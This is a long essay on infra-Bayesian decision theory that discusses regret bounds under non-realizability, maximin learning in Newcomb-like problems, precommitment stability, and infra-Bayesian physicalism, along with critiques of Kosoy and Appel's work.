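The usual guarantees for Bayesian learners assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true, which is called realizability. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, points out that no agent can include every possible environment among its hypotheses. Even without a predictor, an environment might take far more computation to describe than the agent can do, for example because it contains other agents that are just as complex. When realizability fails, a Bayesian agent still updates its beliefs, but it may become confident in a hypothesis that is badly wrong.

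This seems hard to dispute for an agent in the physical world, though it matters less to someone who faces only two boxes and knows the rules. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Appel and Kosoy, 2020) presents the theory mainly as a solution to this problem, and its treatment of predictors as a secondary result that follows naturally.

Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), illustrates partial hypotheses with a small city. One road runs from a residential area to the beach, another from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Every day an agent sets the timing of the traffic lights, aiming to minimize the time drivers spend waiting. The average number of leisure trips is constant, but residents choose between the beach and the cinema for reasons that are hard to predict, such as the weather, the films on show or the traffic lights themselves.

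A hypothesis in this example fixes two averages, the number of trips on the third road and the total number of leisure trips, but not how the leisure trips divide between the beach and the cinema. The agent learns the averages from experience and plans for the division that is worst for it. A Bayesian agent would also need to forecast the division. Standard methods for learning against an adversary don't help, because they work only if the payoff varies in a regular way with the agent's action, and drivers might abruptly change their plans once a red light lasts longer than they will tolerate.

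### Regret against a worst case

To state the guarantee exactly, suppose a hypothesis M gives, for each action a, a closed convex set M(a) of distributions over what the agent might observe. The worst-case value of an action is its lowest expected reward over that set. Write v(M) for the highest worst-case value of any action. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define the agent's regret over T rounds as

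Regret(M, T) = T × v(M) − (the agent's lowest expected total reward in any environment that fits M)

The environment can pick a different distribution from the set in every round, and its picks can depend on everything so far. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some algorithm keeps the regret over T rounds below a constant times Tᵖ, for some p less than 1, whichever hypothesis in the class is true. The average shortfall per round then shrinks to zero as T grows. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the regret is at most 10√T, the average shortfall is at most 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million.

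In Newcomb's problem, one hypothesis is that the predictor foresees each choice with a probability of at least 0.9, whatever happened in earlier rounds. In the worst case under this hypothesis, taking one box is worth $900,000 on average, because the opaque box is full 90 percent of the time, and taking both is worth $1,000, because the opaque box is always empty. If the hypothesis is true, an agent with low regret will average at least about $900,000 a round in a long game, even if the predictor's mistakes come in streaks or depend on how the agent played before.

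Several hypotheses can be true at once. If the predictor is perfect, then "always right", "right at least 90 percent of the time" and "anything can happen" are all true. An agent that can learn all three will average close to $1,000,000, because its regret has to be low against every true hypothesis, including the most favourable one. Appel and Kosoy note that a low-regret agent therefore also takes advantage of environments that aren't hostile.

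Work on learning against an adversary usually compares the agent with the best single action in hindsight, holding the adversary's moves fixed. In Newcomb's problem, that would mean holding the contents of the boxes fixed. An agent that took one box every time and collected a million dollars a round would then have a regret of $1,000 a round, because taking both boxes would have earned that much more with the same contents. The dominance argument for taking both boxes makes the same comparison.

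Appel and Kosoy avoided that benchmark for a different reason. In some problems with multi-step episodes, any algorithm's regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Kosoy describes regret against the worst case as a weaker notion that we accept in order to make fewer assumptions about the environment. This kind of regret also assumes a view about predictors, since v(M) compares the results of each choice when the contents of the box vary with the choice. Someone who takes both boxes can accept every theorem about it and still deny that it measures rational choice. People who think an agent should be judged by what it earns will find the learning argument persuasive.

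### The bounds and their assumptions

Kosoy's thesis gives an algorithm for problems like the traffic lights:

1. Keep every hypothesis that fits the outcomes so far.
2. Find the hypothesis with the highest v(M), and take the action that is best under it.
3. Repeat that action until the average outcome is precise enough to rule out a substantial part of the remaining hypotheses.
4. Discard the hypotheses that don't fit, and start again.

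The agent is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about whatever that hypothesis leaves open. If the hypothesis it favours is right, it earns at least the worst-case reward that hypothesis predicts. If it earns less, the outcomes are evidence against the hypothesis.

Kosoy proves that the regret over N rounds grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors. If the hypotheses are clearly enough separated, it grows only with the logarithm of N. The proof requires that each hypothesis restrict only the average outcome, using linear equations. A fixed number of unknown parameters must describe all the hypotheses and enter the equations linearly. The reward must also be a convex function of the outcome that doesn't change too steeply.

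The traffic example meets these conditions. The claim that the predictor is right at least 90 percent of the time doesn't, because it is an inequality. Kosoy excluded inequalities partly because they make the proof harder, and she also found that simple problems with inequalities often have poor regret bounds.

Appel and Kosoy drop the linear structure and ask which classes of hypotheses are learnable at all. Their answer uses a quantity that roughly measures how far an agent might fall short of a hypothesis that its data can't yet distinguish from its current estimate. Let ε be the size of the differences the agent can't yet detect. The class is learnable if this quantity shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the agent can estimate well enough. It isn't learnable if the quantity shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

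The estimates come from an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the market's prices conflict with it. Another bettor, the pessimist, profits when the market's estimate is higher than the reward the agent gets. The pessimist is necessary because an estimate can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too high. Suppose a hypothesis implies that an action's average reward is at least 0.7, the actual average is 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. Because 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis, only the pessimist bets against that prediction.

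For problems like those in the thesis, Appel and Kosoy improve the bound so that it grows in proportion to the number of unknown parameters instead of its square. They also prove a bound for agents that act over episodes of several steps. With H steps per episode, S states, A actions and T episodes, the regret is at most about

H × √(S³ × A × T)

leaving out constants and logarithms. The best earlier bound grew with T to the power ⅔. Playing a thousand times as many episodes multiplies the new bound by about 32 and the old one by 100.

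This result assumes that the agent can see which state it is in, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the reward in an episode is suitably limited. It also assumes that each episode starts afresh, so no mistake is permanent. Without this assumption, a single experiment might ruin everything that comes after it, and no algorithm could guarantee low regret. Appel and Kosoy don't claim that their algorithm runs in a reasonable time, and they leave open whether any fast algorithm can achieve regret that grows with √T in this setting.

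The general framework covers repeated counterfactual mugging. An action can be a whole policy for one episode, and a hypothesis can assign any closed convex set of outcomes to each policy. For the policy of paying, this could be "half the time the agent pays, and half the time it gets the prize". But the bound for episodes doesn't cover counterfactual mugging, because it applies only when what happens next depends on nothing but the visible state and the action taken. In counterfactual mugging, what happens next also depends on a forecast that the agent can't see. Before the thesis, Kosoy said that nobody had proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for problems with hidden states of this kind, though she thought it very likely that one existed. Neither the thesis nor the later paper contains such an algorithm.

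An agent could treat each policy as a separate option and try them all. Kosoy regards this as blind trial and error that misses the purpose of learning. With two actions and 20 possible observations, there are more than a million policies. A useful algorithm would exploit regularities, for example by working out from a few rounds what the predictor responds to. The existing theorems therefore make learning a good argument for maximin in bandits and in episodes with visible states, but not when the predictor responds to what the agent would have done.

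### Learners that value actions

In repeated Newcomb's problem, an ordinary learner, such as the agent that explored in 1 percent of rounds, learns to take one box if the predictor predicts each individual choice accurately enough. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study a version in which the predictor knows only the probability of each choice.

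In their version, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. Taking one box then pays 10p on average, and taking both pays 10p + 5. The average over the agent's own choices is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But for any value of p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one.

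Bell and colleagues consider agents that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They prove that if such an agent settles on a policy, and its estimates become accurate for that policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the agent takes is the best one available given that it is following that policy. The only ratifiable policy in this problem is always to take both boxes, so an agent that meets both conditions earns 5 when it could have earned 10. An agent that explores too little may do better by luck. It can get stuck on taking one box because it never finds out that, given that policy, taking both would earn more.

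Some agents never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent chooses between two cities and gets 10 if it avoids the one where Death waits. Death knows the probabilities of the agent's choice and picks a city with the same probabilities, so the best policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate can't settle on that policy. Agents do better when their choices become less random gradually. In simulations of a variant where the best policy is to choose one city two thirds of the time, Bell and colleagues found that such agents reliably learned that policy if the randomness faded slowly enough. They also constructed a problem with three actions in which even these agents never settle on a policy.

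These failures come from assigning values to actions. An ordinary learner that chose the probability p directly would get a reward of 5 + 5p, and it would learn to set p to 1 without any worst-case reasoning. Bell and colleagues mention that agents could instead learn the values of whole policies, which would avoid these problems in principle, but they think it remains to be seen whether this is practical. Their results therefore support policy selection more directly than they support maximin.

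### Newcomb's problem in a working program

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues described what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. One of their tests is Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent chooses the probability p of taking one box. The predictor's accuracy α ranges from 0.5, which is guessing, to 1, and it forecasts one box with probability

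p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

The agent expects $10 times this probability, plus $1 when it takes both boxes. Raising p from 0 to 1 therefore changes its expected reward by 10 × (2α − 1) − 1 = 20α − 11. The agent should always take one box when α is above 0.55, where this change is positive, and always take both when α is below 0.55. At exactly 0.55, every p earns $5.50 on average. Over 1,000 episodes at each level of accuracy, the program consistently chose the best policy. With a perfect predictor it earned $10, whereas an agent like those Bell and colleagues studied would have moved towards taking both boxes and earning $1.

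But the program didn't learn to do this, because Aryal and colleagues gave it all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. They acknowledge that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". Each policy then has a single expected value, so there is no worst case to consider, and the program picked the policy with the highest value. They also acknowledge that evidential decision theory recommends taking one box here too. The test shows that the code can handle a reward that depends on the agent's policy, but it isn't evidence for the learning argument or for maximin.

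The other experiments do involve uncertainty. In one, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, as on a slot machine. The first gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change arbitrarily every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm, because it guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, while the first guarantees only 0.3. At worst, the agent averages 0.3 less per round than it would have with the first arm. An agent that always chose the first arm could average 0.5 less than it would have with the second.

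Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were certain of one corner of the permitted range, and some of those agents chose the first arm. They point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. The experiment shows that a Bayesian agent's choice can depend on its prior, but a sensible prior would have done just as well here.

### The cost of caution

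An agent that plans for the worst case might seem bound to waste opportunities. A reader of an early introduction to the theory imagined an agent playing a simple game while a meteor might be about to hit the house. Suppose that if no meteor comes, playing the game is worth 10 and saying goodbye to one's family is worth 0. If the meteor does come, playing is worth −100 and saying goodbye is worth −98. An agent that sets no limit on the probability of a meteor says goodbye, because −98 is the better worst case.

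One of the theory's developers replied that the agent can assign probabilities to its hypotheses and use worst-case reasoning only within each one. Suppose it gives 95 percent to the hypothesis that the game proceeds as normal and 5 percent to the hypothesis that anything might happen. Playing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and saying goodbye is worth −0.05 × 98 = −4.9, so the agent plays. A hypothesis has little influence on the choice if it predicts almost the same disaster for every action.

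This is a good answer for the meteor, but a Bayesian could ask why an agent that can give 5 percent to "anything might happen" shouldn't give probabilities to everything else too. A defender would have to reply that some probabilities would be arbitrary, or that the agent can't calculate them. The agent's designer must then decide which uncertainties get probabilities, and that decision determines how cautious the agent is.

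Aryal and colleagues measured the agents' regret in a problem with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may be safe, or it may be risky, in which case the better arm also has some chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is better but not to whether the world is safe. The table shows each agent's median regret, this time compared with the best policy for someone who knows everything about the world. The Bayesian agents always choose the action with the highest expected value.

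| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4 percent |
| 99 percent | Bayesian that expects 99 percent | 9.6 | 4 percent |
| 99 percent | Bayesian that expects 1 percent | 609.6 | 65 percent |
| 1 percent | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0 percent |
| 1 percent | Bayesian that expects 1 percent | 0.4 | 1.5 percent |

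When most worlds are risky, caution protects an agent from a very bad prior, but a cautious agent does no better than one with a good prior. When most worlds are safe, the cautious agent's median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. An agent that chose the worse arm 99 times, losing 0.4 each time, would have a regret of 39.6.

This doesn't contradict the claim that low-regret agents take advantage of friendly environments, because the program doesn't have low regret in the sense that claim requires. Aryal and colleagues say that their regret bounds are still linear, so the average shortfall need not shrink. Their agent always takes the action with the best worst case and never experiments.

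Suppose instead that "the world is safe" and "the world is risky" were two separate hypotheses, and the agent used an algorithm with low regret against both. It would have to try the better arm often enough to find out whether the trap existed. In a safe world it would end up using that arm, but in a risky world it would suffer some catastrophes while finding out. If we combine the two possibilities in one hypothesis, the agent doesn't need to find out, because always taking the worse arm already achieves the best worst case. The agent's caution therefore depends on what we let it learn, as well as on maximin.

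### Older rules and minimax regret

Maximin has a long history outside this dispute. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the statistical procedure whose greatest expected loss, across all possible states of the world, is smallest. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it had a set of prior probability distributions and chose the option with the highest minimum expected utility over that set. This is Wald's approach when the set contains every distribution, and ordinary Bayesian choice when it contains only one.

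Kosoy uses the Ellsberg paradox to show why people wanted a rule like maximin. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on red the same as a $100 bet on black from the same urn, but they value both bets less when the proportions are unknown. No single prior can explain this, because under any prior the expected values of the two bets on an urn add up to $100. If the agent knows only that the chance of red in the second urn is between 0.3 and 0.7, maximin values each bet on that urn at $30 and each bet on the first at $50.

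Gilboa and Schmeidler's central axiom expresses the same dislike of unknown odds. If the agent is indifferent between two bets, it must like a mixture of them at least as much as either. An equal mixture of the red and black bets on the second urn is worth $50 whatever the urn contains, so this agent prefers it to either bet alone. The axioms describe a cautious agent but don't show that anyone should be one. Kosoy's learning argument is meant to give a reason for this caution. She doesn't claim to have invented the decision rule, but she considers it new to combine the rule with the theory of learning and apply it to problems such as Newcomb's.

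Another cautious rule is minimax regret, which chooses the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available choice. Suppose one option always pays 0.4 and another pays either 0.3 or 0.9. Maximin chooses the first. But the first option could fall short by as much as 0.5, and the second by at most 0.1, so minimax regret chooses the second, as many people would.

Minimax regret doesn't work well with Kosoy's reward for wrong predictions, though, because it leads the agent to take both boxes. Suppose the reward is $1,000,000. If Murphy guesses "one box", taking both boxes would pay $2,001,000, so taking one falls short by $1,001,000. If Murphy guesses "both boxes", taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, so taking both falls short by $999,000. The agent takes both boxes because that shortfall is smaller. A larger reward doesn't help, because it raises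 both shortfalls equally. For the agent to take one box, we would have to compare each policy with what the best policy would have earned if the predictor had foreseen it, which brings back the policy-to-outcome map.

Kosoy replies that minimax regret reduces to maximin if hypotheses can depend on the agent's utility function. One way this might work is to subtract from each payoff the best payoff available in the same circumstances. In the example with two options, the first is then worth 0 or −0.5 and the second is worth −0.1 or 0, so maximin chooses the second, as minimax regret did.

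She has also described an unpublished theorem that, under mild assumptions, almost any guarantee we might want from an agent can be written as maximin over a suitable hypothesis. If this is right, it answers the complaint that maximin is too restrictive. But it also makes recommending maximin less informative, because nearly all the content would be in the choice of hypotheses.

Outsiders have found claims like this hard to assess. David Matolcsi, who wrote a detailed critical review of infra-Bayesianism, reported that Kosoy thought only three people fully understood the original essays. The introduction to that series now has a notice advising newcomers to start elsewhere, partly because the notation is obsolete. The thesis and the 2025 paper are much easier to check because they list their assumptions and prove their bounds, but they cover less than the original essays were meant to explain.

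## Whether counterfactuals need an objective definition

In a discussion of her proposal, Kosoy said she thought logical counterfactuals had been so hard to define because researchers had started from a factual description of the universe, such as a program, and tried to derive counterfactuals from it. The agent was supposed to find every copy of itself in that description, along with anything else "logically correlated" with it, and imagine controlling them all. Nobody had made this rigorous in a way that handled all the standard problems. Kosoy's agent instead learns a subjective description that already contains counterfactuals, and it never arrives at a factual one.

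A factual description of one round of Newcomb's problem might be that the predictor examined the agent and left the opaque box empty, and the agent took both boxes. It doesn't include what would have happened if the agent had taken one box, so we have to work that out. Kosoy's agent instead learns, "If I take one box I get $1,000,000, and if I take both I get $1,000." The agent believes both halves of this statement, so neither has to be derived.

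Causal counterfactuals have a similar problem. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, notes that several authors have used the standard theory of counterfactuals to construct counterexamples to causal decision theory, assuming deterministic laws of nature. Melissa Fusco discusses a very general argument of this kind by Adam Elga. An agent that is confident in some deterministic laws should presumably bet that they are true. A causal decision theorist should also take both boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs are tied to the same laws. Elga argues that no single way of supposing a different choice gives both answers. Roughly, the bet requires holding the laws fixed and taking both boxes requires holding the past fixed, but under deterministic laws a different choice can't leave both unchanged.

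This gives some support to Kosoy's suspicion that the facts don't determine one correct set of counterfactuals. But it doesn't show that counterfactuals are subjective, because the right supposition might depend on the question we are asking.

### Three views of a wrong prediction

Kosoy considers it an error to think that counterfactuals have a meaning independent of any observer. Suppose we ask what would happen if Omega forecast two boxes and the agent took one. She gives three answers:

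- From the agent's point of view, it would have dodged the predictor and reached Nirvana.
- From Omega's point of view, the agent would get nothing and would learn that its beliefs were wrong.
- From a third person's point of view, the question has no definite answer, because it conditions on an event with probability zero.

She doesn't try to decide between them. She thinks we can only ask for some consistency between the points of view. Here all three observers expect the same actual events, in which Omega forecasts correctly and the agent is paid accordingly.

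Omega's answer still seems better founded than the agent's. If the opaque box is empty, taking it alone yields nothing, and anyone could look inside to confirm that it is empty. The agent's belief in Nirvana does no harm because the forecast is never wrong, but for the same reason no observation would refute many other beliefs, such as that a wrong forecast would bring the agent $17, or ruin it. Kosoy chooses Nirvana because an agent that believes in it ends up with good policies, so she needs a standard for what counts as a good policy.

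*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* points out that experiments can't settle every disagreement about counterfactuals in problems like Newcomb's, because an agent never sees the outcome the other choice would have had in the same round. Kosoy's agents don't face this difficulty, because they compare the results of each policy when they follow it. Someone who takes both boxes would say that Kosoy has built her answer into the comparison. So whether counterfactuals are subjective is a separate question from whether this is the right subjective counterfactual to use.

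### What the hypothesis already contains

Even if the agent's description is subjective, somebody has to write down the hypotheses it can learn. Kosoy's model of counterfactual mugging has twelve states, which record what Murphy guessed, how the coin landed, and whether the agent's action confirmed the guess. The agent sees only its reward and whether someone is asking it to pay. To write this model, we need to know that the predictor forecasts the action on heads, that the forecast determines the prize on tails, and that the agent's response on heads tests the forecast. If we leave out the test and its bonus, the worst case is −0.05 for paying and 0 for refusing, so the agent refuses.

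The formalism also doesn't prevent us from treating the wrong thing as a predictor. Joe's career, for example, is evidence about his genes, and we can assume for simplicity that the link is perfect. We could write a hypothesis in which Murphy guesses Joe's career, gives him a father to match, and sends him to Nirvana if he chooses a different career. Joe's worst case is then health if he chooses athletics and disease if he chooses academic life, so he becomes an athlete. Nozick called this reasoning wild. To avoid it, we need to know that Joe's genes aren't a forecast, which looks very much like the knowledge we needed to draw the graph for functional decision theory.

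Kosoy replies that nobody has to pick the right hypothesis in advance. On AXRP, she said that other approaches usually begin with something like a causal diagram, whereas she asks what model an agent would arrive at if it played the same game repeatedly. For example, an agent may not know whether it faces a genuine predictor or the fraud who forecasts one box for everyone. If it takes both boxes once, it will get $1,000 from a genuine predictor and $1,001,000 from the fraud, so it can learn which one it faces in a single round. This test costs $999,000 if the predictor is genuine. If the predictor is a fraud, the agent gains an extra $1,000 in every round by taking both boxes. At even odds, the test is worthwhile for an agent that will play at least 1,000 rounds and cares equally about all of them.

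Repetition would also let Joe distinguish his genes from a forecast. Suppose he could live many times, with his father drawn afresh each time, and could act against whatever his genes incline him to do. If his father doesn't depend on his plans, he will be healthy in some of the lives in which he becomes an academic, and he can discard the hypothesis that Murphy guesses his career. If his genes always matched his career, however he varied his choices, he could reasonably treat them as a forecast.

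I think this is an advantage over functional decision theory, which has no comparable account of how evidence should change the graph. But the agent can learn only hypotheses it started with. Kosoy claims that its payoff converges to that of updateless decision theory if "the relevant hypothesis" is among them. Nobody has shown that an efficient algorithm can learn with a good regret bound when the forecast concerns what the agent would have done in another situation.

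The reply offers less to an agent that meets the predictor once. Let c be its probability that the predictor is genuine, as opposed to a fraud who always fills the box. Then

value of one box = $1,000,000

value of both boxes = c × $1,000 + (1 − c) × $1,001,000

The agent takes one box if c is more than 0.001. Functional decision theory gave the same threshold for a predictor that sometimes runs the agent's function and otherwise looks at a dot on the agent's forehead. To apply the threshold there, we needed to know how often the forecast depended on the agent's function, just as we need to know c here.

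Watching other people play isn't enough to find c, since Joe can also observe that other athletes are healthier. The agent needs to have varied its own choices in similar problems, and it has to judge which problems are similar. Kosoy's theory gives the agent a way to use what it learned from that experience. Without such experience, the choice depends on the probabilities the agent started with, so the difficulty lies in those probabilities instead.

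### Whether a theory would pay to be bound

Kosoy measures her theory against functional decision theory, which she also calls ill-defined. She proposes judging theories by their stability under precommitment to avoid relying on functional decision theory.

To apply the standard, we add an earlier stage to a decision problem, in which the agent may bind itself to a policy. If it does, it makes no further decisions; otherwise, the original problem follows. A decision theory is stable in the enlarged game if at least one of the best policies, by the theory's own calculations, leaves the agent unbound. We therefore don't need another theory to supply the right answer.

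Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem can bind itself to take one box before the predictor makes its forecast. A causal decision theorist expects only $1,000 if it stays free, because it knows that it will take both boxes and that the predictor will foresee this. Binding itself would cause the predictor to fill the opaque box, and the agent would get $1,000,000, so it would pay up to $999,000 to be bound. An evidential decision theorist will take one box anyway and has no reason to pay.

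XOR blackmail reverses their positions. An evidential decision theorist knows that it will pay if the letter comes. With a 1 percent chance of termites, it therefore expects to lose $10,990. It would expect to lose $10,000 if it bound itself to refuse, so it would spend up to $990 to be bound. A causal decision theorist refuses without being bound.

The table shows the most each agent would pay, including in counterfactual mugging with a $100 payment and a $1 million prize. The last column assumes a large enough bonus and the update rule that tracks what each guess would have given the agent elsewhere.

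| Problem | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory | Maximin with the Nirvana trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $999,000 | $0 | $0 |
| XOR blackmail | $0 | $990 | $0 |
| Counterfactual mugging | $499,950 | $499,950 | $0 |

Maximin fails in some games. When the boxes are transparent and the forecast is about the full box, an agent using maximin values the game at $1,000 but would value being bound to take one box at $1,000,000. In a single round of self-coordination, the ordinary version with missing probability chooses the sure $3, though it could get $4 by binding itself to press A both times. The version with an unlimited bonus needs to be bound with the transparent boxes but not in self-coordination.

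These cases fit Kosoy's general results. She states, without proof, that evidential decision theory is stable in every formally causal game of this kind, and that the idealised form of disambiguative decision theory is stable in every pseudocausal one. She expects a similar result for the ordinary form when the game repeats, but she hasn't formulated it. She replaced her first treatment of causal decision theory because it had a problem. In the new version, she guarantees stability only in games she calls trivial, where, roughly, the commitment affects only the decisions it replaces.

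Whether an agent would need to bind itself before the forecast is a better standard for judging its decision theory than agreement with a theory whose counterfactuals nobody can define. If the agent binds itself before the forecast, the predictor can learn about the commitment through ordinary causes, so no calculation needs a logical counterfactual. But the standard can only count against a theory, because an agent that thinks all policies are equally good would never need to bind itself and would pass in every game.

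If the predictor made its forecast before the agent existed, a causal decision theorist sees no benefit in binding itself, because the box is already full or empty. It therefore counts as stable even though it takes both boxes. To fault it, we would have to say that the earlier forecast would have been different if the agent bound itself now, which is the counterfactual in dispute.

It also isn't obvious that an agent should act as if it had bound itself when it hasn't. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes "generalized precommitment" for situations like blackmail, where everyone agrees that you should commit to refusing if you get the chance beforehand. That is good advice before a threat arrives, but someone who has already been threatened may ask why a commitment they never made should affect what they do now.

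Schwarz doesn't judge a choice by how well off the people who make it end up. On his view, a rational agent might well pay to be bound to an irrational choice, just as someone might pay for a pill that made them irrational if a predictor rewarded irrationality. Kosoy's standard therefore doesn't settle the old dispute, but it gives people on her side a way to compare theories without assuming that functional decision theory is right.

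### When the agent can compute the forecast

Transparent boxes reveal the forecast to the agent before it chooses, but an agent might also work out the forecast while the box is still closed. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses a problem of this kind, known as agent simulates predictor, which Gary Drescher described. The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent reasons, and the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full. An agent using updateless decision theory may then reason itself out of the million:

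1. It simulates the predictor and finds out whether the opaque box is full.
2. It now regards the forecast as settled, whatever it does itself.
3. With the contents settled, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so it takes both.
4. The predictor understands that the agent reasons like this, so it leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

An agent that couldn't run the simulation, and took one box for reasons the predictor could follow, would get $1,000,000, so having more computing power has left the agent that can run it with less money.

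In Vladimir Slepnev's formal model, either the agent or the predictor has more computing power, and the other has axioms strong enough to prove that the first side's axioms are sound. An agent using proof-based updateless decision theory takes one box for the right reasons in one of these arrangements and takes both boxes in the other. So searching for proofs sometimes produces the right map from policies to outcomes, but we can't rely on it.

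The always-right assumption works here if somebody supplies the map. The policy "take one box whatever the simulation shows" leads to a full box, so the agent should choose it. Running the simulation would do no harm if the agent ignored the result, so its mistake is to use the result. But an agent that has to derive the map itself must calculate exactly what the forecast is and then suppose that the forecast would have been different.

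Kosoy's method has a different problem, because it requires that Murphy's guess stay hidden. Suppose we treat the computed forecast as an observation and let Murphy guess how the agent will respond to it. An agent that takes one box whatever it computes is then worth $1,000,000, since Murphy can't forecast two boxes without being contradicted. An agent that always takes both is worth $1,000. But an agent that does the opposite of whatever it computes contradicts every forecast, so it is sure to reach Nirvana and ranks highest under maximin. In reality, the predictor would be wrong or fail to produce a forecast, and the agent would get no bonus. The hypothesis therefore has to specify what happens in those cases, which the Nirvana trick was supposed to make unnecessary.

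Kosoy claims that Turing reinforcement learning, an extension of her theory, solves the problem. The agent has a core that learns and a computer on which the core can run any program. The core treats the computer as part of its environment, so it learns about mathematics by running programs and observing the results. Simulating the predictor is then an action like any other, and Kosoy says the agent can learn "whether it's better to be predictable or predicting".

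This might work in repeated play if the predictor can foresee the core's policy, including whether it will run the simulation. The core would then get $1,000,000 a round if it skipped the simulation and took one box, but only $1,000 if it ran the simulation and took both. A core that compared these payoffs would stop simulating the predictor. However, Kosoy made the claim in a brief reply, without a theorem or a worked model. Any learner that compared whole policies would also reach this result, so it would support policy selection more than maximin.

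She makes a related claim about a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a calculation, such as a distant digit of pi. An agent that can't do the calculation can't distinguish its result from a random one, so it should pay as it would with a real coin. The core's own computing power then determines which mathematical facts it treats as open when it chooses a policy, even if its computer could work out more of them. This boundary seems sensible, although an agent with a slightly stronger core might refuse to pay in the same situation.

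### Which computations the world runs

Kosoy first proposed that agents could do without an objective description. Later, Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* gave a formal account of which computations a physical world runs, including the agent's own. This is close to the old task of locating the agent's computation, except that the answer depends on the hypothesis.

A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about physics and mathematics. The mathematical part covers the outputs of all the programs under consideration, which the agent can be uncertain about. A procedure called the bridge transform determines which facts about the programs are present in the physical world. We may change a program's output freely as long as the physical state doesn't have to change with it. If the physical state would have to change, then the world is running the program.

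For one program with two possible outputs, the transform gives a simple formula. Suppose the agent has no idea what the output is, but knows how likely each physical state would be given each output. Then

greatest probability that the world isn't running the program = 1 − d

where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions over physical states. If the physical state is just whether a box is full, d is the difference between the two probabilities that it is full.

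Leaving aside the agent's own action, suppose the opaque box is full with probability 0.9 if the agent's program outputs "one box" and 0.1 if it outputs "both". Then d is 0.8, so the probability that the program is running is at least 0.8. For the fraud, the box is full whatever the output, so d is 0 and the contents are no evidence that anything ran the program. The transform therefore distinguishes the fraud from a genuine predictor, even if the fraud's forecast happens to match the agent's choice.

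But the figures 0.9 and 0.1, which describe how the box depends on the output of the agent's program, came from the hypothesis. Functional decision theory couldn't derive this dependence. The bridge transform turns such a hypothesis into an account of which computations are running, but it doesn't determine which hypothesis is right. A learning agent might discover that, although Kosoy and Appel hadn't yet proved regret bounds for this theory.

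The theory also needs sets of distributions. With a single distribution, the transform implies that more or less every program is always running. Kosoy's example is whether the universe is running 2 + 2. If the output could only have been 4, there is no alternative to compare it with, so the answer is always yes. For similar reasons, the agent's counterfactuals are meaningful only if it leaves its own future behaviour open.

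To evaluate a policy, Kosoy and Appel keep only the possibilities in which the agent's program behaves as the policy prescribes. The obvious version requires this for every history the program could receive as input. They object that this would make the agent responsible for copies of itself with fake memories, and an agent that can't trust its memories can't learn. They prefer to require it only for histories the agent could really have reached, where the world ran its program at each earlier step. They call this definition tentative because their only result in its favour was that a policy's evaluation doesn't depend on what it prescribes for impossible inputs.

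The theory oddly limits what an agent can want. The bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't, since a closer look at the world might always reveal another computation. Murphy can therefore assume that any computation the agent dislikes is already running, so the dislike doesn't affect the agent's choices. Kosoy and Appel conclude that running more computations can never count as worse, which they call the monotonicity principle.

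For example, suppose an agent cares only about its own experiences, and the only ones it can have are being in a red room and being in a green room. The agent must rank having both experiences at least as high as having either one alone, and must rank having neither as the worst outcome, even if it hates red rooms. More generally, such an agent must regard death as the worst thing that can happen to it, and must never object to extra copies of itself, whatever those copies experience.

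Most people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that an agent may never be certain death is final, that something may be wrong with the formalism, or that we should accept the principle. One easy repair is to drop the extra possibilities that Murphy exploits, but then learning more about the world would no longer reliably narrow down which computations the world runs. In a review a year later, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every solution she knew required biting "a strange philosophical bullet".
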